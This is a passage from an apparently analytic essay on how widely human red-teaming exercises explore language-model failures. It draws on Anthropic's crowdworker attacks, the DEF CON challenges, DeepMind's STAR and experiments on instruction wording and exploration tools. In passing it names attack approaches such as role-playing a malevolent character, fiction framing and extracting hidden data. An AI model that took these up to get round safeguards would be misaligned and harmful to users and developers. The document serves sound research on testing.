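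Reviewers then tagged each of 1,000 sampled attacks with up to two of 20 topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. The tag "Other" was also common, which suggests that even a list written after reading many of the conversations left a good deal out.

The researchers also identified two gaps in the exercise's coverage. The models had learned partly from Python code, but no worker asked for harmful code. Anthropic's own staff also found that they could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the workers' nearly 39,000 attacks. The second gap is especially informative because different people found it in a separate search.

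The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three of them rated each sampled attack from 0 to 4, as the original attacker had done. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Across the four raters, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Attackers reported success about 35 per cent of the time. If each rater also judged about that share of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 would mean two raters agreed on about 77 per cent of attacks, compared with about 55 per cent by chance.

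Disagreement on this scale also affects the estimate of what remains unseen. The Good-Turing estimate depends on how many kinds of failure were found only once, and a single rater can add or remove one of these by changing a borderline score. One rater's mistakes would not eliminate a kind of failure with 500 examples.

### Twenty-one challenges at DEF CON

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in 2023 gave people a list of challenges instead of an open brief. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations by 2,244 people, broken down by challenge. The most popular challenge, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, accounted for 2,350 conversations, or 13 per cent. The least popular accounted for 191, or 1 per cent. In that challenge, people had to show that a model treated similar questions inconsistently because it was overcorrecting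 for a minority group.

The effective number of challenges is 15.6 out of 21, which is a fairly even spread. The spread is even largely because every contestant could see a list of 21 different targets and didn't have to think of any. The figure does not cover failures that the organisers left off the list.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for the 21 tasks, just over two minutes each, and that the top prize was a graphics card. Under those conditions it makes sense to choose quick tasks. Extracting a card number requires one success, while the overcorrection challenge required contestants to get answers about two groups and compare them. The multilingual inconsistencies challenge, which had the third-fewest conversations, also required a comparison, between two languages.

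Success rates are consistent with this. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions for faulty maths, 61 per cent for invented geography and 45 per cent for legal misinformation. Those challenges ranked second, sixth and eighteenth in number of conversations. Three challenges are too few to establish a pattern, and contestants may have enjoyed maths more than legal questions.

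The organisers had aims besides coverage. Singh and colleagues argue that such public events also teach people how AI systems fail, and a contestant can learn that from an easy task as well as from a hard one. A winner's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the DEF CON organisers changed the brief in 2024 and asked for flaws missing from the model's published documentation. This at least directs people away from failures the developer already knows about.

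### Four sets of conversations on one map

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison between exercises. It describes a Google DeepMind exercise in which each red-teamer received generated instructions specifying which rule to get the model to break. The researchers combined samples of dialogues from this exercise with samples from Anthropic and DEF CON, and added conversations that users of a proprietary AI system had flagged as undesirable. They sorted all the dialogues into twenty clusters and published the counts, so readers can calculate the effective numbers.

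For the Anthropic sample, the squares of the twenty counts add up to 1,709,637. The total count is 3,767, and dividing its square, 14,190,289, by the sum of the squares gives 8.3. The values for the other columns are calculated the same way.

| | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |
| Effective number of clusters | 8.3 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
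| Largest cluster | Requests for help with malicious acts (21%) | Refusals and AI training (18%) | Gender and race bias (25%) | Advice and recommendations (30%) |
| Share in advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Share in image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Share in "unable to respond" | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% | 5.3% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude from a visual inspection of their map that STAR has comparably broad coverage and low clustering. The counts are less favourable to STAR, which has the lowest effective number of the three red-teaming sets. This need not be a fault, because its organisers deliberately collected many dialogues about race and gender.

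The score depends on which categories are used. DEF CON scores 15.6 out of 21 when the categories are its own challenges and 10.3 out of 20 when they are these clusters.

Each of the three exercises was narrow, but they concentrated on different clusters. Pooling all their dialogues gives an effective number of 15.4, far higher than for any one exercise alone. Any two exercises overlap by only 34 to 41 per cent, measured by adding up the smaller of their two shares in each cluster. This is some reason for an organisation with a fixed budget to prefer several exercises with different briefs and people to one large exercise.

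Even the pooled set has large gaps. The last three rows of the table together account for 49 per cent of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1 per cent of the pooled red-teaming dialogues. The result for advice doesn't depend much on where the researchers drew the boundary of the advice cluster. A separate cluster of recommendations and fact-seeking contains 6 per cent of the DEF CON dialogues. Merging it with the advice cluster would raise DEF CON's share to 6.4 per cent and the users' share to 33.6 per cent.

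Users may flag problems that these exercises did not prioritise, such as bad restaurant advice or an unjustified refusal, so red-teamers did not necessarily miss half of all harms. Common uses also produce more flags because they are common. Some of the worst failures may produce no flags, since someone who obtains working instructions for a bomb has no reason to report the conversation. Red-teamers look for such failures because they are severe, even if they are rare.

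Technical differences contribute too. For example, STAR's red-teamers could not upload documents, so they could not encounter some of the failures that users did. The clusters also reflect the models' replies, not just people's requests, and the four sets came from different models. A cluster called "unable to respond" may reflect how one model words its refusals more than what people asked.

Still, people often ask chatbots for advice, and bad advice about medicines or debts can do serious harm. An organiser who saw these counts would have good reason to read a sample of the flagged advice before deciding that red-teamers could ignore it.

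### How practitioners judge coverage

Many red-teaming datasets start from older ones and inherit their gaps. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing datasets, and they mostly adopted those datasets' definitions of harm. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it contained examples from every category in a published list of risks. Such a dataset covers the list, but the researchers note that practitioners rarely questioned whether the list was complete.

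One practitioner found that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, contained more than 100 harmful actions, but that most were rewordings of the same few. Another saw the same problem in AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial prompts. Even counting categories can miss this repetition if each category contains one idea in many versions.

Personal judgement also determines which prompts go into a dataset. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. This is a reasonable priority, but someone who later reuses the dataset may take the small number of fake news prompts as evidence that fake news is rare.

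Of the practitioners who collected conversations between people and models, one fixed 22 categories in advance, while another read the conversations first and then sorted them into six. Fixed categories make exercises easier to compare but can hide unexpected results. Categories drawn from the data can capture those results, but they depend on who does the sorting. A third practitioner doubted that any dataset could be representative, because new attacks keep appearing.

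The interviews are better evidence of how people think about coverage than of how much of it they achieve, because the researchers did not compare the datasets with an independent set of failures. They invited the creators and users of popular public datasets first, and only three of the 22 who agreed to take part worked in industry. Companies that red-team their own models may work differently.

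### When red-teamers persist and when they switch

Totals can't show whether an early success changed what someone did next. A person who wrote ten scam prompts and ten medical prompts may have alternated between them or written all of one kind before starting the other. The figures in the DEF CON slides work out to nearly eight conversations per person, but they don't show whether people moved to a new challenge after a success.

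A log with times and outcomes would help. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), participants attacked a simulated company network for many hours with broad goals, such as finding valuable machines and stealing files. They kept notes and reported hourly on the techniques they had planned and used, while the researchers recorded their behaviour on the network.

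An investigator could use such a log to measure how often people repeat a technique after it works and after it fails, as in the cyber-defence games described earlier. The experiments also gave participants new objectives every four hours. If people kept using techniques that suited the old objective, that would be better evidence of habit than repetition after a success, because their original reason for choosing those techniques would no longer apply.

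But network attackers have different incentives from Dana. Once inside a company's network, an attacker usually wants to build on that access, which often requires persistence. Dana already has her scam email, so the thirtieth version adds very little.

### Anchoring and the other explanations

The brief is the strongest influence visible in these records. The DEF CON clusters follow the list of challenges closely. The maths cluster holds 9.2 per cent of the sampled dialogues, and the challenge on faulty maths accounted for 9.5 per cent of all conversations. Two clusters on passwords and personal or financial data hold 25 per cent of the sample. The three challenges on the hidden card number, bad security advice and administrator access also accounted for 25 per cent of all conversations, although the clusters and challenges match only approximately. Weidinger and colleagues write that the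 earlier exercises had not made releases of personal data a key target, but the DEF CON organisers, at least, explicitly asked for one.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. Discrimination and hate speech became the most common topics, possibly because the instructions asked workers to make the AI say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". These records support Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that participants were never told to look for.

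Pay is the best explanation for the templates, because it rewarded speed and the templates saved time. It explains less about why workers chose insults. Workers earned the same whether or not an attack succeeded, so they had a financial reason to choose quick attacks but not to choose effective ones.

Recruitment may explain why nobody asked for malicious code, if few of the crowdworkers could program. But the instructions also described the task as getting an AI to *say* bad things, which might have kept a programmer from thinking of code. Ganguli and colleagues mention a possible remedy for each, which are to bring in more experts and to tell workers they could try attacks involving code. They had decided against more detailed instructions because they wanted to encourage creativity. The role-play attacks are even harder to explain, because Anthropic's staff differed from the crowdworkers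 in knowledge, pay, time and familiarity with the models.

Anchoring could have contributed to all of this. A worker who read the example topics may have kept returning to one of them, and a contestant who started with the credit card may have looked for other secrets to extract. But the other causes also explain every pattern in the records that anchoring could explain. Comparing more exercises would not help much, because time and incentives vary too. In the exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the time available ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the incentives ranged from prize money to appeals to help make AI safe.

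The written plans from Anthropic's exercise come closest to the evidence an investigator would need, because they record each worker's idea before the attack began. But a worker who planned to elicit insults and then spent the whole conversation doing so may only have been following the plan. The exercise had no second group with different example topics, so nobody can tell which plans the examples inspired.

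## Whether different instructions widen the search

There seems to be no published trial, even from 2025 or 2026, that randomly assigns human red-teamers different instructions and compares how widely they search. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found little earlier research on how instructions affect people who probe AI systems. Their own experiment used AI attackers, and they hope it will lead to studies with people. The other evidence comes from creativity tests, software design, intelligence analysis and one large red-teaming exercise without a comparison group.

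Breadth-oriented prompting means instructions that ask for or assign varied targets, hypotheses or viewpoints. An organiser can tell Dana to try as many kinds of harm as she can, or assign medical advice as the topic of her next conversation. The organiser can also require her to list hypotheses before she tests any of them, such as four possible reasons why the chatbot wrote the scam email.

Asking Dana for variety works only if she can think of something other than scams. Assigning her targets removes that problem, but only for the targets on the organiser's list. Asking her to list hypotheses makes her come up with alternatives herself, though she may then pursue only her favourite.

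### Asking for variety

Psychologists study requests like this with tests of *divergent thinking*, such as listing uses for a cork or a newspaper. In most of these tests, the instructions are to give as many ideas as possible (Acar, Runco and Park, 2020). Researchers can score the number of ideas (fluency), the number of categories they fall into (flexibility) and how unusual they are (originality). Flexibility is the closest of these to coverage, because someone who lists ten things to wrap in a newspaper has ten ideas but perhaps only one category.

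People have more creative ideas when the instructions tell them to be creative, which is one of the oldest findings in creativity research (Nusbaum, Silvia and Beaty, *Ready, set, create*, 2014). Across studies, this instruction raises originality by about 0.8 standard deviations on average and has almost no effect on the number of ideas. Flexibility, the range of categories the ideas cover, rises by about half a standard deviation on average, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. Longer time limits also make ideas more original without clearly spreading them over more categories.

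Dana might therefore respond to "be creative" by writing stranger scenes, such as an opera in which the con man sings the email, but still write only about fraud. Her group could still cover a wider range of attacks. If originality means having ideas that few others have, more original red-teamers may spread out as a group even when each stays with one kind of harm. But their ideas would have to differ from one another's, and tests that score individuals provide little evidence on whether they would.

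In the research that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, the effect of the instruction "be creative" also varied between tasks and depended on the other instructions. If an organiser asks for variety but also sets a quota of attacks, participants may meet the quota without varying their attacks. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to be creative, but their pay rewarded speed and some of them relied on templates. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that developers often set broad goals hoping for varied attacks, but don't always get them.

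Small changes in wording can affect how far people move away from familiar ideas. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019), Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph gave 42 postgraduate students an hour to design a health and fitness app. All the students received the same 25 features, but one group's list called them "ideas", such as "The system might measure calorie intake", while the other's called them "requirements" and replaced "might" with "shall". Two judges then scored the anonymised designs for originality and practicality.

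If one design were picked at random from each group many times, the design from the "ideas" group would score higher on originality more often than lower, by 49 percentage points. The "requirements" group would lead by 41 points on practicality. The confidence intervals run from 13 to 74 points for originality and from 6 to 67 for practicality, so both effects could be much smaller. In a second experiment with 34 students, requirements in order of priority again led to less original but more practical designs.

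Mohanani and colleagues expected this result because looser wording leaves people less certain about what to do, which encourages exploration. An organiser could try the same thing at no extra expense by listing harms that Dana "might" look into instead of harms she "shall" test. But the experiment measured how unusual each student's single design was, so it cannot show whether someone given the looser wording would try a wider range of designs. The loss of practicality could matter too, since a developer may learn little from an ingenious attack that no user would attempt.

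### Assigning varied targets

In the STAR exercise at Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues left much less for red-teamers to think of. A program generated instructions with up to five parts, which told the red-teamer to:

1. Get the model to break a particular rule in the company's safety policy, such as its rule on hate speech.
2. Use a low, medium or high level of adversariality, meaning how aggressively to attack.
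3. Imitate a particular use of the model, such as searching for information or entertainment.
4. Choose any topic, but commit to it before starting the conversation.
5. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, target a particular demographic group.

The program chose the demographic group at random from a set of race and gender labels and combinations of the two. Red-teamers then talked with the model, usually for more than ten turns. Afterwards they reported whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other, so the record could include failures they had not been asked to find.

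If Dana had to test for stereotypes about Hispanic women while searching for information, she could not spend the session on scam emails, but her early idea could still affect the topic she chose. The instructions set the level of adversariality but otherwise left the technique to her, so she might try to break one rule after another by framing her requests as a scene in a novel.

More than 200 red-teamers produced 8,360 dialogues in January 2024. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the targeted groups, except for "non-binary", "Asian and male", and "Hispanic and male", labels for which the organisers could not recruit enough people. The even spread is useful evidence that red-teamers can follow detailed assignments, but weaker evidence that they can search widely, because a program that picks groups at random will produce an even spread as long as people follow their assignments.

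Spreading attacks evenly within one area also doesn't ensure that they cover other areas. An organiser could divide 1,000 attacks equally among ten demographic groups and still learn nothing about medical advice. STAR had the lowest effective number of clusters of the three red-teaming exercises in the comparison of four sets of conversations.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones, because the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises also had clusters. In the latest version of their paper, they claim only that STAR's coverage was similar to that of the other exercises. Even this comparison can't show the effect of the instructions, because the exercises differed in many other ways. DeepMind could have tested that effect by randomly assigning half of its red-teamers an open-ended brief for the same model, but STAR had no such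 control group.

Assigned targets did help the researchers find a pattern that depended on race and gender together. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men, although it was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. With an open brief, red-teamers might have made too few attacks on each combination of race and gender for anyone to notice the pattern.

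However, the number of combinations grows quickly. If an organiser has 10 rules, 3 levels of adversariality, 5 uses and 20 demographic groups, there are 3,000 combinations, and 8,360 dialogues would provide fewer than three for each. This is a problem only if the organiser wants to compare every combination. A comparison of the five uses overall would have 1,672 dialogues for each use. Red-teamers can also keep only a limited number of requirements in mind, which is why Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five.

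Another advantage of random assignment is that the organiser knows the chance of selecting each target, which the coverage estimates in the previous section require. But the estimates describe coverage of the organiser's list, so they will be weak evidence about real use unless the list reflects what users ask for.

### Assigning the labellers

When an attack targeted a demographic group, STAR's organisers also tried to assign the dialogue to labellers from that group, called in-group labellers. These labellers judged that the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases.

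The paper gives two figures for how often out-group labellers found a violation, 30 per cent in the text and 39 per cent in the results table, so the comparison is uncertain. The table also gives 41 per cent for both hate speech and stereotypes, which should combine to 41 per cent overall. The true gap between in-group and out-group labellers is therefore probably about 4 to 6 percentage points, not the 15 implied by the text. In-group labellers flagged hate speech more often (50 per cent against 41), but the difference for stereotypes (44 per cent against 41) could easily be due to chance.

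The labellers' written reasons suggest that the two groups paid attention to different things. In-group labellers more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group labellers seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. Assigning one labeller from each group might therefore cover more of the qualities that matter than two from the same group. The organisers aimed to use in-group labellers, so the dialogues that went to out-group labellers may also have differed in ways that affected the ratings.

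Weidinger and colleagues also varied who made the attacks. Members of the targeted group made half of them, and other people made the rest. The two sets of attackers had similar success rates, but they may still have tried different stereotypes.

When two labellers' ratings differed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Some disagreements came from unclear rules. For example, labellers disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke a rule. Dana's scenes from novels would raise the same question, and more labellers would not settle it if the instructions didn't specify whether the rule covers fiction.

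### Forty-five versions of the instructions

The 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of red-teaming instructions, though it used language models in place of people. Their review identified thirteen ways in which red-teaming instructions and conditions differ, including length, worked examples, definitions of harm, time limits and incentives. For the experiment, they used five instruction sheets from exercises with people, which came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

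A language model rewrote the five sheets into 45 versions, each asking for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy at one of three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the least specific version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific emphasised step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

The attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, then revised them automatically in response to the target's replies. With five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10 and counted a score of at least 6 as a success. The attack success rates were:

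| Kind of harm | Low specificity | Medium specificity | High specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

As instructions become more specific, the overall success rate falls and then partly recovers, but only psychological harm contributes to the recovery. For the other two kinds of harm, more specific instructions led to fewer successes. On the target GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 0.139 with the least specific instructions to about 0.05 with the others. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggered the model's safeguards. Attackers with broader instructions could also choose an easier harm, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better attack.

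Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 0.217, compared with 0.144 for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, 0.151 compared with 0.187. Medium-length instructions had the lowest rate by length, at 0.149, compared with 0.180 for short ones and 0.192 for long ones.

These averages could mislead if, for instance, the instructions with examples also covered harms that were easier to elicit. Feffer and colleagues therefore used a *mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates several influences at once. It predicts each attack's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) from the instructions' specificity, length, examples and definitions. It also adjusts for how much easier or harder attacks were for each target model, kind of harm and original sheet.

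All four properties still predicted success after the adjustment, but the effect of instruction length reversed. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the simple averages and worse in the mixed model.

In the same analysis, a target model one standard deviation more vulnerable than average multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, and a kind of harm one standard deviation easier to elicit multiplies them by 1.24. As a rough guide, a success rate of 17 per cent would rise to about 21 per cent for the more vulnerable model and 20 per cent for the easier harm. The type of harm an organiser asks about can therefore affect the success rate nearly as much as the choice of AI system. This may be less true of a more varied set of systems, as all five main targets had openly available weights. In total, the mixed model explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in whether attacks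 succeeded.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced proprietary model, first as a target and then as the attacker, and reported the same main patterns. The patterns are therefore not limited to one weak attacker.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those for specificity. The researchers deliberately varied specificity, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sheets it came from. The averages imply that only two of the five sheets had examples, so that comparison is between two organisations' instructions and three others'. The sheets also differ in length, tone and suggested tactics, and collecting thousands of attacks doesn't make up for having only five sheets. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that definitions might even increase success in a fairer comparison.

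Language models may also respond to definitions for reasons that do not apply to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm can make a model refuse. A definition of fraud in Dana's instructions would not make her refuse to continue, and it might help her recognise when a vague scam email doesn't count as fraud.

Success rates do not measure coverage. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples help by giving the attacker a pattern to imitate, which could raise the success rate while narrowing the search. To check for this, researchers could sort the attacks into clusters and compare the effective number of clusters for each version of the instructions.

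### Listing hypotheses before testing

Intelligence agencies use a formal method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to make people consider alternatives. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed it to reduce confirmation bias. Analysts list all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and give less attention to evidence that fits them all equally well. They choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They then check whether changing their assumptions would change the conclusion, and list future observations that could support or contradict it.

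If Dana used the method, she might hypothesize that the chatbot complies with requests for fiction, requests in someone else's voice, or long requests of any kind. Her successful scene fits all three hypotheses, so she would see from the table that trying another scene like it wouldn't help her distinguish between them.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the method on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive half a day of training in the method and then use it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

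| | Trained analysts | Untrained analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all four hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

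The method led analysts to consider more of the evidence, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

One reason may be that the method gives no guidance on how common each possibility is to begin with. The Conda made up 30 per cent of the population, and the Acanda only 5 per cent. After all the evidence, the probability was 46 per cent for the Conda and 8 per cent for the Acanda. Dividing the final probability by the starting one shows how strongly the evidence favoured each tribe:

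Conda: 0.46 / 0.30 ≈ 1.5

Acanda: 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6

An analyst who ignored the sizes of the tribes would therefore consider the Acanda about as likely as the Conda, when the Conda were nearly six times as likely. A red-teamer could make a similar mistake by listing eight possible explanations for a failure and treating a very unusual one as just as likely as the rest.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as the method requires. Most people in both groups added up the evidence for and against, which is arguably better because it uses more of the information. When trained analysts listed future observations to look for, 22 would have supported their conclusion, 19 would have contradicted it, and 27 could have done either.

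In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami report the judgements that the same analysts made after the task, so the paper is not an independent trial. They found that analysts with the training gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities than analysts without it. Probabilities are incoherent if, for example, those for the four tribes do not add up to 100 per cent.

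The biggest limitation for red-teaming is that the researchers supplied all four hypotheses, whereas Dana's main difficulty is thinking of alternatives. Dhami and colleagues describe two earlier studies by Kretz and others, with 27 junior engineers, that did count how many hypotheses people generated. People using the method did not consistently outperform those using two other techniques. The studies were small, and the other techniques were not designed for testing hypotheses.

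Evidence in red-teaming is also less clear-cut, because a chatbot may respond differently to the same prompt. Karvetski and Mandel point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that people could assume was accurate.

A trial with law students comes closer to a search, because they had to choose what to find out. For *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 students a criminal case with a main suspect. The students could ask six of 24 questions, 12 about incriminating information and 12 about exonerating information. Some had learned about Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and the rest had received general information about biases.

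Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias towards guilt for the method to correct. The students also did not apply the method properly. Someone else had written the 24 questions, so the trial could not show whether the method helps people think of new ones.

How people lay out their hypotheses may matter more than whether they use the full method. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues compared layouts of the same information in an experiment with 161 people. People were less likely to show confirmation bias when each hypothesis had its own row. Neither the usual layout, with hypotheses in columns, nor a paragraph of text had this benefit. Reading along a row may make it easier to consider all the evidence about one hypothesis before moving to the next. Dana could easily put her explanations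 in rows, though this experiment, too, concerned how people weigh evidence they already have.

A list may widen a search more if people have to test every item on it, as people tested both rules in the DAX and MED version of Wason's task. An organiser could have Dana try one prompt for each explanation on her list before she returns to the con man.

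## Whether exploration interfaces widen the search

If an organiser asks Dana to list hypotheses, she still has to think of them herself. An *exploration interface* helps by showing what she has tested and suggesting areas she hasn't. Researchers have tried several of these tools on people, mostly in sessions of under an hour. Some studies measured whether people considered more kinds of target and some measured whether they found more failures, and the two measures can give different results.

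### Building a map of things to test

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that research on testing AI models had mostly dealt with how to write test cases and neglected what to test. Testers therefore tend to keep searching near the first problems they find. The researchers built a tool called Weaver to suggest other areas to test.

The tester types in a *seed concept*, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then sends a language model a set of standard requests about it, for example to list its types, its consequences, the motives behind it and the people who oppose it. By default, Weaver uses 25 kinds of request, based on the relations in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. It repeats the process on the answers, producing a map of about 500 concepts in half a minute.

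Few testers would read 500 concepts, so Weaver starts by showing ten. It looks for a set whose members are relevant to the seed but far apart from each other, which means a set with a high value of

Score = (sum of the distances between all pairs in the set) + α × (sum of the members' relevance)

Weaver calculates the distances from the concepts' embeddings. For relevance, it uses a second language model to calculate the probability of the sentence "[concept] often occurs in the context of [seed]". The number α sets how much relevance counts compared with distance.

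Suppose Dana's seed is "online scams" and the tool has room for two of these four concepts (the numbers are invented):

| | Relevance | Distance from phishing emails | Distance from fake bank emails | Distance from romance scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.9 | – | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fake bank emails | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |
| Romance scams | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – |
| Weather forecasts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

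If α is 1, the best pair is phishing emails and romance scams, with a score of 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.2. Phishing emails and fake bank emails score only 1.9 because they are nearly the same. If α is 3, the second pair scores higher, by 5.5 to 5.4. If α is 0.2, the best pair is phishing emails and weather forecasts, which are varied but not useful to Dana.

There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten concepts from 500, far too many to compare. Weaver therefore starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one that adds least to the score. In the example with α at 1, it would first remove fake bank emails, which add 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, and then weather forecasts. This leaves the best pair, although the method isn't guaranteed to find the best set. The tester can then expand any concept, ask for more, or add their own.

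Yang and colleagues checked the maps against lists of concepts for four tasks and found about 91 per cent of the listed concepts on them. Two lists came from earlier research and two from what students in their own experiment had thought of without the map. The result therefore shows that the maps contain most of what people already think of, but gives little evidence of whether they include failures that nobody has imagined.

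The maps also missed some combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. Combinations can matter a great deal, as they did with race and gender in the STAR exercise.

### More ground in the same time

Yang and colleagues tested Weaver with 20 graduate students, who looked for mistakes in how ChatGPT classified sentences. In one task, ChatGPT classified sentences as in favour of feminism, against it or neither, and in the other it did the same for combating climate change. Each student did one task with the map and the other without it, and the researchers balanced the order of both the tasks and the tools. Students had AI-suggested test cases both times, so the comparison isolates the map's effect better than one with no AI help would.

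Students spent 25 minutes testing, then five minutes picking out more concepts worth testing. The researchers added the last five minutes to imitate a longer session, because a pilot had shown that writing test cases takes longer than finding concepts.

With the map, students identified 57.6 per cent more concepts. This is not very surprising, since they could select a suggestion instead of thinking of one. They also reached 47.7 per cent more clusters of similar concepts, which is more informative. The researchers formed these clusters only from concepts that students had chosen, so Weaver's suggestions did not count if everyone ignored them.

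Students with the map kept reaching new clusters, while those without it increasingly refined concepts they already had, and the gap widened as they went on. Because people's later ideas tend to resemble their earlier ones, one would expect 58 per cent more concepts to bring a much smaller gain in clusters. The cluster count includes any cluster in which a student had at least one concept, so unlike the effective number of clusters, it ignores how evenly students spread their attention.

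Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, found a smaller gain with a different kind of tool. They asked 16 university students to write instructions for an AI system that moderates comments, once for a campus forum and once for restaurant reviews. The tool generates comments that the current instructions might handle badly. When a student marks a decision as wrong, the tool prompts the student for the reason and generates three similar comments to test whether the reason applies more generally. For comparison, each student also used a simpler version, in which they wrote every test comment themselves. The researchers again balanced the order.

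In sessions of up to ten minutes, students' test comments covered an average of 13.8 of 24 categories with the full tool and 11.7 with the simpler one. The categories described, for example, how severe a comment was and whom it criticised. Students also marked the AI's decision as wrong for 52 per cent of test comments with the full tool and 27 per cent without it.

This compares AI-generated tests with none, so it can't show whether the particular design helped. The full tool also led to about twice as many test comments (179 compared with 86) but only 18 per cent more categories. Lee and Kahng acknowledge that the extra tests explain part of the gain in coverage. Participants complained that the generated comments lacked variety, and generating close variants of a failure helps more with examining that failure than with finding a different one.

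### Why more concepts did not bring more failures

Students found about 11 failing cases with or without Weaver's map. Yang and colleagues expect the map to help in longer sessions, when testers without it would run out of concepts sooner than testers who have it.

This is plausible because the students may have run out of time before they ran out of ideas. They found a failure about every 2.3 minutes. Suppose a student can think of 10 concepts alone and 16 with the map, and spends five minutes testing each. In a 25-minute session, the student would test five concepts either way. The map would make a difference only after 50 minutes, when a student without it would run out of concepts to test.

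But the researchers never ran the longer session, and the extra five minutes produced concepts rather than failures. The forecast depends on whether the model fails on the concepts the map adds. If it handles most of them well, a tester could spend an hour on them and find fewer failures than someone who kept testing a known weakness. Testers without a map might also get new ideas from a surprising reply, a colleague or a night's sleep.

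A tester who has run out of new concepts can still find failures. Dana can write scam scenes all week, and the chatbot may fall for most of them. A longer trial might therefore find no difference in the number of failures but a large difference in the number of kinds. The 11 failures in the original result could also have included few kinds or many. Most students in the experiment believed the map helped them find more varied faults, but this was only their impression.

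Yang and colleagues also worked for about three hours with each of two practitioners who were testing their own products. One was using a language model to turn transcripts into instructions, and discovered that it always listed the steps in the order the speaker mentioned them, even when they needed rearranging. Both had already been working on their models for some time, so it is encouraging that they found anything new. But researchers also sat with them and offered feedback, which could have helped as much as the map.

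### Showing people what they have tried

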